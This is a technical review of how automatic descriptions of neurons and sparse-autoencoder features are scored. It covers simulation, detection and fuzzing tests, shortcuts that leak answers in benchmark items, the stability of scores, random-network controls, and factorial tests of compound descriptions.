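The calculation leaves out the five excerpts with the highest activations. These excerpts might also mention 2001, since texts about one year often mention the next. Such mentions could expose this particular error, but not one involving a word from unrelated texts.

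The effect also appeared with real units. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation on only 25 highly activating and 25 random inputs, the score fell for 60 per cent of units in the extra-labels check, compared with 99.9 per cent when they used all the inputs. Correlation's result on neurons with known meanings dropped from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below recall's.

A better metric does not solve this problem if the sample stays unbalanced. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses F1 to test short rules for sets of words, such as "starts with b". F1 passes both checks, but the samples contain fixed numbers of words from inside and outside each set, which the paper acknowledges favours broad rules. For the letter-based sets, it calculates F1 on the whole test vocabulary instead.

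*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature on up to 50 firing and 50 random silent examples. Its metric is AUC, the probability that a firing example gets a higher prediction than a silent one. AUC fails the extra-labels check. If a description wrongly covers one example in 1,000, the 50 silent examples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including such an error. The paper also uses up to 50 harder examples, on which the feature is silent but a similar feature fires. These are more likely to reveal a description that is too broad.

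### Testing GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 (out of about 300,000) that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They looked separately for inputs that fit the description but don't make the neuron fire, and for inputs that make it fire but don't fit the description.

For the first kind of error, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. For the second, they searched a large collection of texts for passages that made the neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether they fit the description. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95 per cent were valid. Most of the mistakes concerned spelling, which a simple program could check.

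Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and the F1 score 0.56. The neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that fit their descriptions, and half of the inputs that made them fire did not fit. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday, but fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions still contained some information, because pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero.

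The low recall may be partly due to the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted any positive activation as firing, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the excerpts with the highest activations. A higher threshold would exclude weak activations on unrelated words and might raise recall. But it couldn't raise precision, because the neuron would count as firing on no more of the inputs that fit the description.

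Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score and the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1. A description with a simulation score of 0.95 was therefore no more reliable than one with 0.8. The simulation score might still separate good descriptions from bad ones over its full range, which this sample doesn't cover.

They also tested whether a description fits a group of neurons better than a single one. For each description, they chose neurons from the same layer with similar descriptions and fitted a weighted sum of their activations to predict whether an input matches the description. The F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. However, 16 random neurons from the layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their descriptions helped little.

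### Testing descriptions on generated images

Image describers can write phrases for which no dataset has labels. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a text-to-image model to generate pictures from each description. It runs the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and averages the neuron's grid of activations to get one number per image.

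They compare the neuron's activations on generated and control images in two ways. The first is AUC, which here is the share of generated-control image pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation. A perfect description scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The second is the mean activation difference, which subtracts the average activation on control images from the average on generated ones and divides the result by the standard deviation on the control images.

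The test worked well on output neurons with known classes. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. Kopf and colleagues then compared three description methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. One of these, CLIP-Dissect, uses the image-and-text model CLIP to match neurons with words from a long list. Another, INVERT, chooses the label whose images the neuron best separates from other images.

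| Describer | Lowest and highest average AUC in six networks |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44–0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78–0.95 |
| INVERT | 0.73–0.96 |

INVERT had an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN had a disadvantage because it often wrote phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues accept this as a limitation of the test, but argue that people should be able to understand a description without further explanation. This objection applies more to "similar patterns" than to "white areas", which a person can understand and test.

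More generally, the test favours descriptions that are too specific. Pictures generated from "dog" and from "pet" would all make the pets neuron fire, so both descriptions would get about the same AUC, although "dog" leaves out cats. If the neuron responded more strongly to dogs than to cats, "dog" would even score higher.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to how the test labels its images. It counts every control image as a negative example, even though some may show dogs. The test therefore gives sensible results only with a metric that missing labels hardly affect, and such a metric can't detect a description that is too specific. In their missing-labels check, the version of AUC that CoSy uses fell for only 53 per cent of units, and a mean activation difference fell for 60 per cent. They suggest measuring precision with generated inputs and recall with existing data, as Huang and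 colleagues did for text.

*LINE*, which repeatedly proposes descriptions and tests them on generated images, had an average CoSy AUC between 0.93 and 0.97 in six settings. But the correlation between the neurons' activations and SigLIP's estimate of how well each image matched the description was between 0.03 and 0.08. The three other describers in the comparison also had low correlations, all below 0.07, so the low values may partly reflect how the researchers used SigLIP.

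The two measures sometimes ranked the describers differently. On a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect (0.93 vs. 0.85) but a lower correlation (0.051 vs. 0.064). The same reversal occurred on a ResNet-50 trained on scenes.

### Correlation across a whole dataset

A follow-up study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured correlation with human judgements instead of generated images. People judged which images fit a description, whether or not the neuron fired on them. Rating all 50,000 images in the probing dataset three times would have cost about $600 per description.

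To reduce the number of ratings needed, they chose the images likely to affect the correlation most, such as those with a high activation that SigLIP also scored as fitting the description. They weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The simulation score has no such correction, so its top excerpts count as much as its random ones. The method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling for the same accuracy.

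Rating errors were a second problem, because workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. If only 50 of 50,000 images fit a description, one worker with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 of those 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined two ratings per image with a prior probability from SigLIP. Testing a description then took 90 images and cost 72 cents.

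They first used SigLIP alone to compare many describers on two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives the average correlation for some of the describers. "Weighted sum" is Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 method, restricted here to one concept.

| Describer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one concept | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 |
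| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Logical forms, three concepts | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 |

MILAN, Network Dissection and the logical forms rank here in the opposite order from their BERTScores. The logical forms, which agreed least with human wording, predicted the neurons' activations best of the three, though still poorly. Two describers that write free text, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, did at least as well as the logical forms on both networks, so this result doesn't prove that formulas are generally better than ordinary language. Network Dissection and the logical forms were also at a disadvantage because their concept list lacks many of the animal species that these classifiers distinguish. Both methods, like MILAN, are designed for a grid of activations, which the transformer neurons in this test don't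 have.

The highest average for the transformer was 0.35, from weighted sums that averaged nearly two concepts. In the study with human raters, which covered five describers with one description per neuron, the one-concept version again did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for the other three. The ratings used SigLIP, which may have favoured this version because it also uses SigLIP to choose concepts. But it still came first when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimates with the same prior for every image, with 0.18 on the ResNet and 0.15 on the transformer.

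Oikarinen and colleagues were surprised that the describers based on large language models did not do better. They suggest that these methods focus on the highest activations, which makes the descriptions too specific, and that description quality varies more from neuron to neuron.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activations that a linear prediction from the description can account for, which is about 4 per cent for a correlation of 0.19 and 12 per cent for 0.35. Even a correct description would usually have a correlation below 1, because a label that only records whether a concept is present can't predict how strongly the neuron responds to each image that contains it. Rating errors lower the correlation further.

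Sparse-autoencoder features might be easier to describe than ordinary neurons, because each is more likely to respond to a single concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a model to predict the activations of such features in DINO, a vision model, from their descriptions. For a standard autoencoder, the average correlation was 0.35 on photographs of birds and 0.28 and 0.20 on two more general collections. These averages are close to the best averages for ordinary neurons, but they come from only ten test images per feature. Features from Top-K autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations, scored substantially lower.

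## How far can automatic scores of descriptions be trusted?

A simulation score needs a predicted activation for every token, which becomes expensive when a sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025) introduced two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, which ask a language model only for yes-or-no answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites estimates of about $3,600 to score 100,000 features by simulation and $588 to score them by detection. Researchers use these scores to compare describers and sparse autoencoders, so a fault in the tests can affect many results.

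### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a language model called the scorer reads a description and a set of excerpts, and decides which excerpts fit the description. The feature fires on some excerpts (the positives) and not on others (the negatives). In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Suppose a feature fires on the names of weekdays and its description is "days of the week". In detection, the scorer should accept "The shop opens on Tuesday" and reject "The shop opens at noon". In fuzzing, it should accept the first sentence with a mark on "Tuesday" and reject the second with a mark on "noon". Of the two methods, only fuzzing can distinguish this feature from one that fires on the word "on" before a weekday, because both features fire in the same sentences but the marks would be on different words.

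A common measure for both tests is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected).

A perfect scorer gets 1. Guessing gets 0.5 on average, and so does accepting every excerpt.

### Scoring well without the description

Chen's October 2026 preprint examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small. The software had cut each positive example to 17 tokens around the highest activation, so the feature fired most strongly on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. It then marked every token with at least 30 per cent of the highest activation. The negative examples had no activations to mark, so the software picked positions at random. But it restarted its random number generator for each example, so it marked the same positions in every negative for a given feature, and these almost never included the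 ninth token.

A rule can therefore ignore the description and the text, and answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same items.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. Negatives had an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens. If those marks were at truly random positions, about a fifth of the negatives would have one on the ninth token, and the rule would wrongly accept them. The rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that could be due to chance.

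A second rule uses only the number of marks. Negatives had more marks than positives, which averaged 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969 regardless of where the marks were. The shortcut therefore doesn't depend on the reconstructed positions.

Chen found similar shortcuts in other collections of test items, including some built with delphi, EleutherAI's current software for these tests. The table's last row gives correlations from a simulation test, and the other rows give balanced accuracy in fuzzing.

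| Test items | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 features in GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 features in Gemma 2 | Decide by the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, 50 features in GPT-2 small | "Yes" if one fixed position has no mark | 0.978 | not measured |
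| OpenAI, 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL | Predict firing throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The delphi result shows how such a rule works. The software marks one fixed position in every negative, but only 4.3 per cent of positives have a mark there. The rule accepts the other 95.7 per cent of positives and rejects every negative, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.957 + 1), or about 0.98. In general, a rule that uses only the marks can score at most

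½ × (1 + D),

where D, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks on positives and negatives differ. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive would make D zero, and no such rule could then beat guessing on average. Chen proposes this remedy but has not tested it.

The shortcut in OpenAI's data comes from the order of the excerpts, because the published files list the five with the highest activations first. GPT-4 did not see this order when it made its predictions, so it can't have used the shortcut. But the example shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which words matter. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation at all its tokens would score 0.288, compared with GPT-4's 0.160.

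### Do the scorers use these shortcuts?

The language models in these tests received no feedback on their answers, so they had no obvious way to learn that the ninth token mattered. For the first 50 features on Neuronpedia, each scorer saw 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 items where the feature fired but the ninth token had no mark, and rejected all five where the ninth token had a mark but the feature did not fire. This is evidence that they did not use the rule, though from very few items. But they tended to be more accurate on features where the number of marks was a better guide (a rank correlation of about 0.3), so they may have used that cue.

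A scorer trained on such data can learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens make a feature fire, and tested it on 100 other features. Its predictions correlated at 0.526 with the real activations. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, 83 per cent of that score. On ordinary text without the position cue, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193.

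For this ordinary text, Chen cut 64-token windows from web pages, with the highest activation at a random position in each. Chen also added windows chosen at random. The best rule that predicted firing at one fixed position scored 0.015. A scorer called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 across 49 features, but only 0.013 when Chen gave it descriptions of other features, so it must have used the content of the descriptions.

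Jev is a commercial product from TypeSafe AI, which has not disclosed its design or training data. Chen works at another company, Dimension Gate, and reports no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that other researchers can test, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the finding doesn't depend on Jev alone.

Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features appear best described, using criteria preregistered before the analysis. The test did not show that the cue reorders features. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text and 0.51 with the scores of the centre-position rule. Jev's average score was lower on ordinary text (0.331, compared with 0.478 on the excerpts), but the windows there were also longer and more of them came from random text.

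This result doesn't rule out a smaller effect on the order. When Chen applied the same test to artificial rankings, it detected reordering in every trial only when the position cue had a weight of at least 0.7 in the scores. A cue with half that weight could move many features in the ranking and go undetected.

### The same feature can get very different scores

Even without a shortcut, a score can depend on details of the procedure. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this with about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the features repeatedly, each time changing one part of the procedure, and calculated the intraclass correlation:

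ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes between runs. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores across runs, and one near 0 means that a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in another. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

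| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of firing examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Describer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Each run used ten excerpts chosen at random from the 100 with the highest activations, and this choice had a large effect on the scores. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one run overlapped with those in another no more than expected by chance, which with 250 features is less than one feature in common. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of excerpts accounted for 59 per cent of the total variance, while the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7 per cent.

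These figures reflect changes in the descriptions as well as the reliability of the scorer, because a new set of examples can lead to a different description, and a worse description should get a lower score. Rewording tests the scorer more directly, because the meaning stays the same. Simulation and detection scores were stable under rewording, but fuzzing scores were not. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable on its own. However, the ICC is also low when all features have similar scores, even if each score is fairly steady. The study's published simulation prompt also calls for one number per text, so the simulation results may not apply to tests that predict every token.

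In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, seemed to encode different concepts on different datasets. Testing a description only on the dataset that produced it would not reveal such a difference.

A description may score lower on new texts because the feature fires only in computer code or legal writing, not because the test is faulty. However, van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, the Pile and C4, where this explanation is less likely. They recommend repeating each evaluation with several random sets of examples and reporting how much the scores change.

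### Average scores in SAE benchmarks

Average scores are much steadier than scores for single features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In one test, a form of detection, one language model describes 1,000 randomly chosen features and another uses the descriptions to predict which new excerpts make each feature fire. Across five runs on the same autoencoder, the average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

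When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.002. Single features could still have large errors, because independent errors mostly cancel in an average of 1,000. If the errors were independent, a single feature's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06. The average can therefore be useful for comparing two autoencoders even if it is unclear which of their features have good descriptions. Chanin estimates that two single-run averages must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

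Differences between similar autoencoders can be too small for these tests to detect. Chanin trained four versions of one design, three times each, and compared them on 34 measures. The differences between versions clearly exceeded the random variation between training runs on only seven measures, which did not include the description score.

Two other SAEBench tests had more serious faults. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing a few features affects one concept and leaves related ones alone. When the test removed 50 or more features, its score fell during training, as if the autoencoder were getting worse. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing features can correct a biased classifier. On artificial data with known features, this test gave a perfect autoencoder a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin could not check the description score this way because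 the artificial features have no meaning in language.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a problem with another standard measure, the share of variation in activations that an autoencoder reproduces. One autoencoder reproduced 99.96 per cent of the variation for Qwen 2.5 7B, but almost all of that variation lay along a single direction, and the autoencoder failed to reproduce a third of what lay in other directions.

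### High scores for random features and networks

A description can also score well when the feature is random. Chanin replaced a trained autoencoder with one that had random weights, adjusted so that about the same number of features fired at once. The average description score, from 200 features, was 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained autoencoder. Training clearly raised the score, but 0.790 means little without that comparison. Chanin reports that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) found that random features could match trained ones on this kind of test, so the size of the gap may depend on how researchers construct the random features.

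The language model in these comparisons was trained. Its activations already group related words and contexts, so even a random feature may respond to a recognisable group. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also score well.

A transformer with random weights still converts each word into its own set of numbers, so a feature could fire reliably on "Tuesday" before the network has learned anything. "The word Tuesday" would then be an accurate description with a high score, but the score would not be evidence that training had taught the network about weekdays.

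### Four controls for a credible score

Each of these problems suggests a comparison to report alongside a score.

| Control | What the tester does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled description | Gives the scorer another feature's description | The score does not depend on the description, or the description is so general that it fits most features |
| Best rule that ignores the description | Predicts the answers from the position or number of marks, or the order of excerpts | The test items give away the answers |
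| Fresh data | Uses excerpts the describer has not seen, including some from another collection | The description fits only the examples or the kind of text it came from |
| Random network | Repeats the whole procedure on a network with random weights | The score reflects patterns in the text or the method, and not what the network learned |

A shuffled description can't replace the second control, because a wrong description can mislead a scorer into rejecting items it would otherwise get right from their position. The shuffled score can therefore understate how much the scorer gains from a shortcut. When Chen gave the small trained scorer the wrong descriptions, it kept 31 per cent of its score, but the same model trained without descriptions reached 83 per cent.

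Shuffling is also a weak test of precision. The description "animal" is too broad for the neuron that fires only on pets, but it would still easily score higher than a random description about tax law. A harder test would use the description of a similar feature, such as one that fires on farm animals.

Scoring descriptions on fresh data requires care with the software. In the version of delphi that Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also been shown to the describer. Computing activations on new text can introduce errors too. When Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's excerpts, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.08 without the special token that marks the start of a text and 0.98 with it.

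Chen's test on ordinary text included a shuffled description, rules based on position, and newly computed activations, but no network with random weights. Jev's score of 0.331 is therefore good evidence that the descriptions help predict when features fire. Showing that the features reflect something GPT-2 learned would require running the same test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

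## How can each part of a compositional description be tested?

A description with several parts can get a good score even if one part is wrong. For example, "grass", "animals" and "grass near animals" can all fit a neuron's top examples. Scoring them on a whole dataset may not distinguish between them either, because animals and grass tend to appear together in ordinary photographs.

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of grass with animals, 20 of grass alone, 20 of animals alone and 850 of neither. The grass neuron fires on 80, 2, 3 and 17 of these, respectively. A second, balanced collection has 100 photographs of each kind, and the neuron fires at the same rates, on 80, 10, 15 and 2 of them. The table gives the F1 score of four descriptions on each collection.

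| Description | Ordinary collection | Balanced collection |
|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| animals | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| grass OR animals | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| grass AND animals | 0.79 | 0.77 |

In the ordinary collection, leaving out the animals lowers the score by only 0.05, a difference that a few labelling errors could hide. In the balanced collection it lowers the score by almost 0.2.

### Testing AND against OR

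The balanced collection is a factorial design, a standard way to find out how two factors combine. The tester measures the neuron's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it fires, for each of the four combinations. The interaction is then

I = r(both) − r(grass only) − r(animals only) + r(neither).

In the example, adding animals raises the firing rate by 0.70 with grass (from 0.10 to 0.80) but by only 0.13 without it (from 0.02 to 0.15). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.57.

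| Neuron | Both | Grass only | Animals only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect "grass AND animals" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect "grass OR animals" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Perfect "grass" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The invented grass neuron | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

An interaction of 0.57 supports AND over OR. With 100 photographs per combination, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.45 to 0.69, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance.

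The threshold for firing could still be misleading. For example, a neuron's activation might start at 0 and rise by 1 for grass and by 1 for animals. This neuron only adds, but it looks like a perfect AND with a threshold of 1.5 and a perfect OR with a threshold of 0.5. Calculating the interaction directly from the activations avoids this problem, because it gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

The same design can show when a neuron responds to a feature that merely accompanies the one in its description. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects lung opacity but really responds to a hospital's markings on its scans. Testing the neuron on scans of clear lungs with the markings, and of opaque lungs without them, would show which of the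 two it responds to.

### Testing NOT and "near"

To test (water OR river) AND NOT blue, a tester can change only the colour of the water in a picture. The neuron should stop firing when the water turns blue and keep firing when it turns brown or green. If it also stops for brown water, "green water" may be a better description. Mu and Andreas turned the water blue, but they report a change in the network's answer, which is only indirect evidence about the neuron.

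Sometimes the dataset has no inputs that could test an exclusion. For the earlier example "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", no picture showed a ball pit in a dining room, though an image generator could draw one. The optimal search by La Rosa and Gilpin discards the simplest cases of this kind. If no pixel is labeled both "cat" and "dog", then "cat AND NOT dog" covers the same pixels as "cat", and the algorithm ignores the longer formula. This rule does not remove the dining room from the ball-pit formula, because excluding it changes which flowers the formula covers.

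The word "near" needs another comparison, because the photographs with both grass and animals may include animals at any distance from the grass. A tester could paste the same cow into copies of one photograph, at increasing distances from a patch of grass. The neuron's firing will change when the cow leaves its receptive field, whatever the neuron has learned, so only a change while the cow is still inside the receptive field is evidence that the neuron is sensitive to distance.

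To test a relation with a direction, the tester can swap the roles, as in "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog", and check whether the neuron fires on only one of them.

### Removing one part at a time

A full factorial test of ten concepts would need 1,024 combinations. It is cheaper to remove each clause j from the description D in turn and measure how much the score falls:

Δ_j = score(D) − score(D without j).

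For the invented neuron that fires on water that isn't blue, removing "NOT blue" from the description lowers the IoU from 0.57 to 0.36, so the clause contributes 0.21. The size of the drop depends on the inputs. Removing "animals" from the grass neuron's description lowers the IoU only slightly in the ordinary collection but much more in the balanced one, so clause deletion works best on balanced inputs.

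A small fall in the score when a clause is removed does not always mean that the clause is wrong. If most rivers also have the label "water", removing either word from "water OR river" changes little, but removing both would ruin the description. Some descriptions in ordinary language also have no separable parts. "Near animals" can be removed from "grass near animals", but no phrase can be removed from "two of the same object next to each other" without changing the meaning of the rest.

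Like the factorial and distance tests above, clause deletion is a proposal based on ordinary experimental practice, not an established procedure for neuron descriptions. In the study by Mu and Andreas, nine additional concepts raised average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, an average of about 0.004 each, so clause deletion would probably show that many of them contribute very little.

### Functions with a known description

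Another approach is to test the describer on artificial functions whose correct descriptions are known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 such functions. Most operate on numbers or strings of letters, but 275 imitate parts of a language model.

Of these functions, 140 respond to words about one subject, such as plants, and 60 respond to words about either of two subjects, such as winter sports or plants. To run them, the researchers instructed Vicuna, an open language model, to answer 1 if a word was related to the subject and 0 if not. The function's value is the probability Vicuna assigns to 1. This value averaged 0.85 for words that people had associated with the subject and 0.08 for words from other subjects. The remaining functions map one thing to another, sometimes with an exception. For example, one returns a country's capital unless the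 country is in Asia.

The describer is given only the inputs and outputs of a function. To score its description, a second model reads the description and three examples, and picks the example that belongs to the function. Random guessing would score 0.33. The table shows GPT-4's scores when it could choose its own inputs, when it received a fixed set of examples, and when it had both.

| What GPT-4 had | Subjects | Relations |
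|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Fixed examples, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did badly on subjects because it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. Experiments could still help it refine a description. For a function about road transport, it found high values for "car" and "bus" and values near zero for "airplane" and "boat". It then described the function as responding to ground transportation vehicles, although it had measured only 0.13 for "train". Testing the word "ground" separately would have caught the mistake.

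A description can score well even when a part is missing. For a relation with an exception, only two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so a description that omits it can still score 0.8. The test was also lenient on functions that change strings. GPT-4's descriptions of these functions scored 0.82, but the programs it wrote to reproduce the functions were right only 23 per cent of the time.

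Schwettmann and colleagues found that compound functions were usually harder to describe than simple ones, and that GPT-4 could miss small exceptions. They report that the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. They suggest that FIND could also measure whether a describer identifies each component of a compound function. This would be close to a clause-by-clause test, although the functions about subjects use only OR. AND would be simple to add by telling Vicuna to answer 1 only if a word is related to both subjects.

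The MAIA paper applies the same idea to images, using synthetic neurons with known descriptions. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses the search for counterexamples.

### Descriptions of neurons in monkeys

A striking result for generated images comes from the neuroscience paper *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026). It describes neurons in the macaque visual cortex, in V1 (an early stage of visual processing) and V4 (an intermediate stage). The study used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings from monkeys to predict how each neuron would respond to a new image.

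The twins predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then read detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and wrote a description of what activates the neuron. For neurons that are normally active enough to be suppressed, it also described what suppresses them, using captions of the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses. An image generator drew new pictures from each description, and a search adjusted their position, size and rotation to suit the neuron.

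A neuron passed if the predicted response to its best picture was more extreme than the predicted responses to 95 per cent of natural photographs. The last column gives the pass rate for random photographs with the same adjustments.

| Area | Description | Neurons | Passed | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | What activates the neuron | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | What suppresses it | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
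| V1 | What activates the neuron | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | What suppresses it | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is strong evidence that the descriptions contain information about the neurons. However, these are predicted responses, and no monkey saw the generated pictures. The V4 results cover only the 52 per cent of recorded neurons that the twin predicted well. The training data for Gemini, the image generator and the V4 twin all overlap heavily with the photographs used for screening, so the descriptions may work less well on other kinds of image.

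The study does not test the parts of a description separately. Many V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture, and a picture generated from the whole description contains all of them, so the study covers only the condition of a factorial test in which every feature is present. For example, one V4 neuron responds to eye-like shapes on a background of any colour. The generated pictures activated it strongly but didn't fully reflect that range of backgrounds. Pictures of the same shape on different backgrounds would show which details the description could leave out.

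The descriptions of what suppresses a neuron resemble a NOT clause and need to be tested with the activating feature present. If a neuron responds to "eyes AND NOT stripes", the useful test is a picture of an eye with stripes. A picture of stripes alone should not activate the neuron, but neither would many other pictures without eyes, so that result doesn't show that stripes suppress it.

### Why longer formulas fit better

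The best possible IoU never falls as the maximum formula length grows, and La Rosa and Gilpin note that it would approach 1 with no limit on length. This is because a long enough formula can pick out the firing pixels almost one group at a time, even if the groups have nothing in common.

The number of candidates also grows quickly. With c concepts and three connectives, the number of formulas with up to n concepts is

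N = Σ_{k=1}^{n} 3^{k−1} × c(c − 1)…(c − k + 1).

For 1,105 concepts, this gives the 12 billion formulas mentioned earlier for up to three concepts, and about 5 × 10³⁴ for up to ten. These counts include equivalent formulas such as "water OR river" and "river OR water", but even without duplicates, some formulas will fit a neuron well on one dataset by chance.

Chance fits could also help explain why longer formulas separate neurons that share a single label. When formulas were ten concepts long, each one belonged to just one neuron, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign that neurons are highly specialised. But with so many possible formulas, even neurons that differ only by random noise would probably get different ones.

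### How much data a large set of descriptions needs

Yan and colleagues calculated how far a description's score on a probing dataset can be from the score it would get on unlimited data of the same kind. They treat describing a neuron as machine learning in reverse, since it means finding a label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. The same theory can therefore bound the error in both cases.

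Let C be the set of candidate descriptions, |C| their number and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If the inputs are a random, independent sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every candidate is at most

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2m) ).

For accuracy, m is the number of inputs in the dataset, but for IoU it is only the number of inputs on which the neuron fires or the description holds. The formula includes |C| because the proof divides the risk δ equally among the candidates. It also follows that the true score of the winning description is at most 2r below that of the best candidate.

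The table applies the formula to the numbers of candidates above, with a risk of 5 per cent.

| Candidates | Number | m for an error of at most 0.05 | m for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description fixed in advance | 1 | 740 | 18,400 |
| Single concepts | 1,105 | 2,100 | 53,500 |
| Formulas of up to three concepts | 12 billion | 5,400 | 134,500 |
| Formulas of up to ten concepts | 5 × 10³⁴ | 16,700 | 418,000 |

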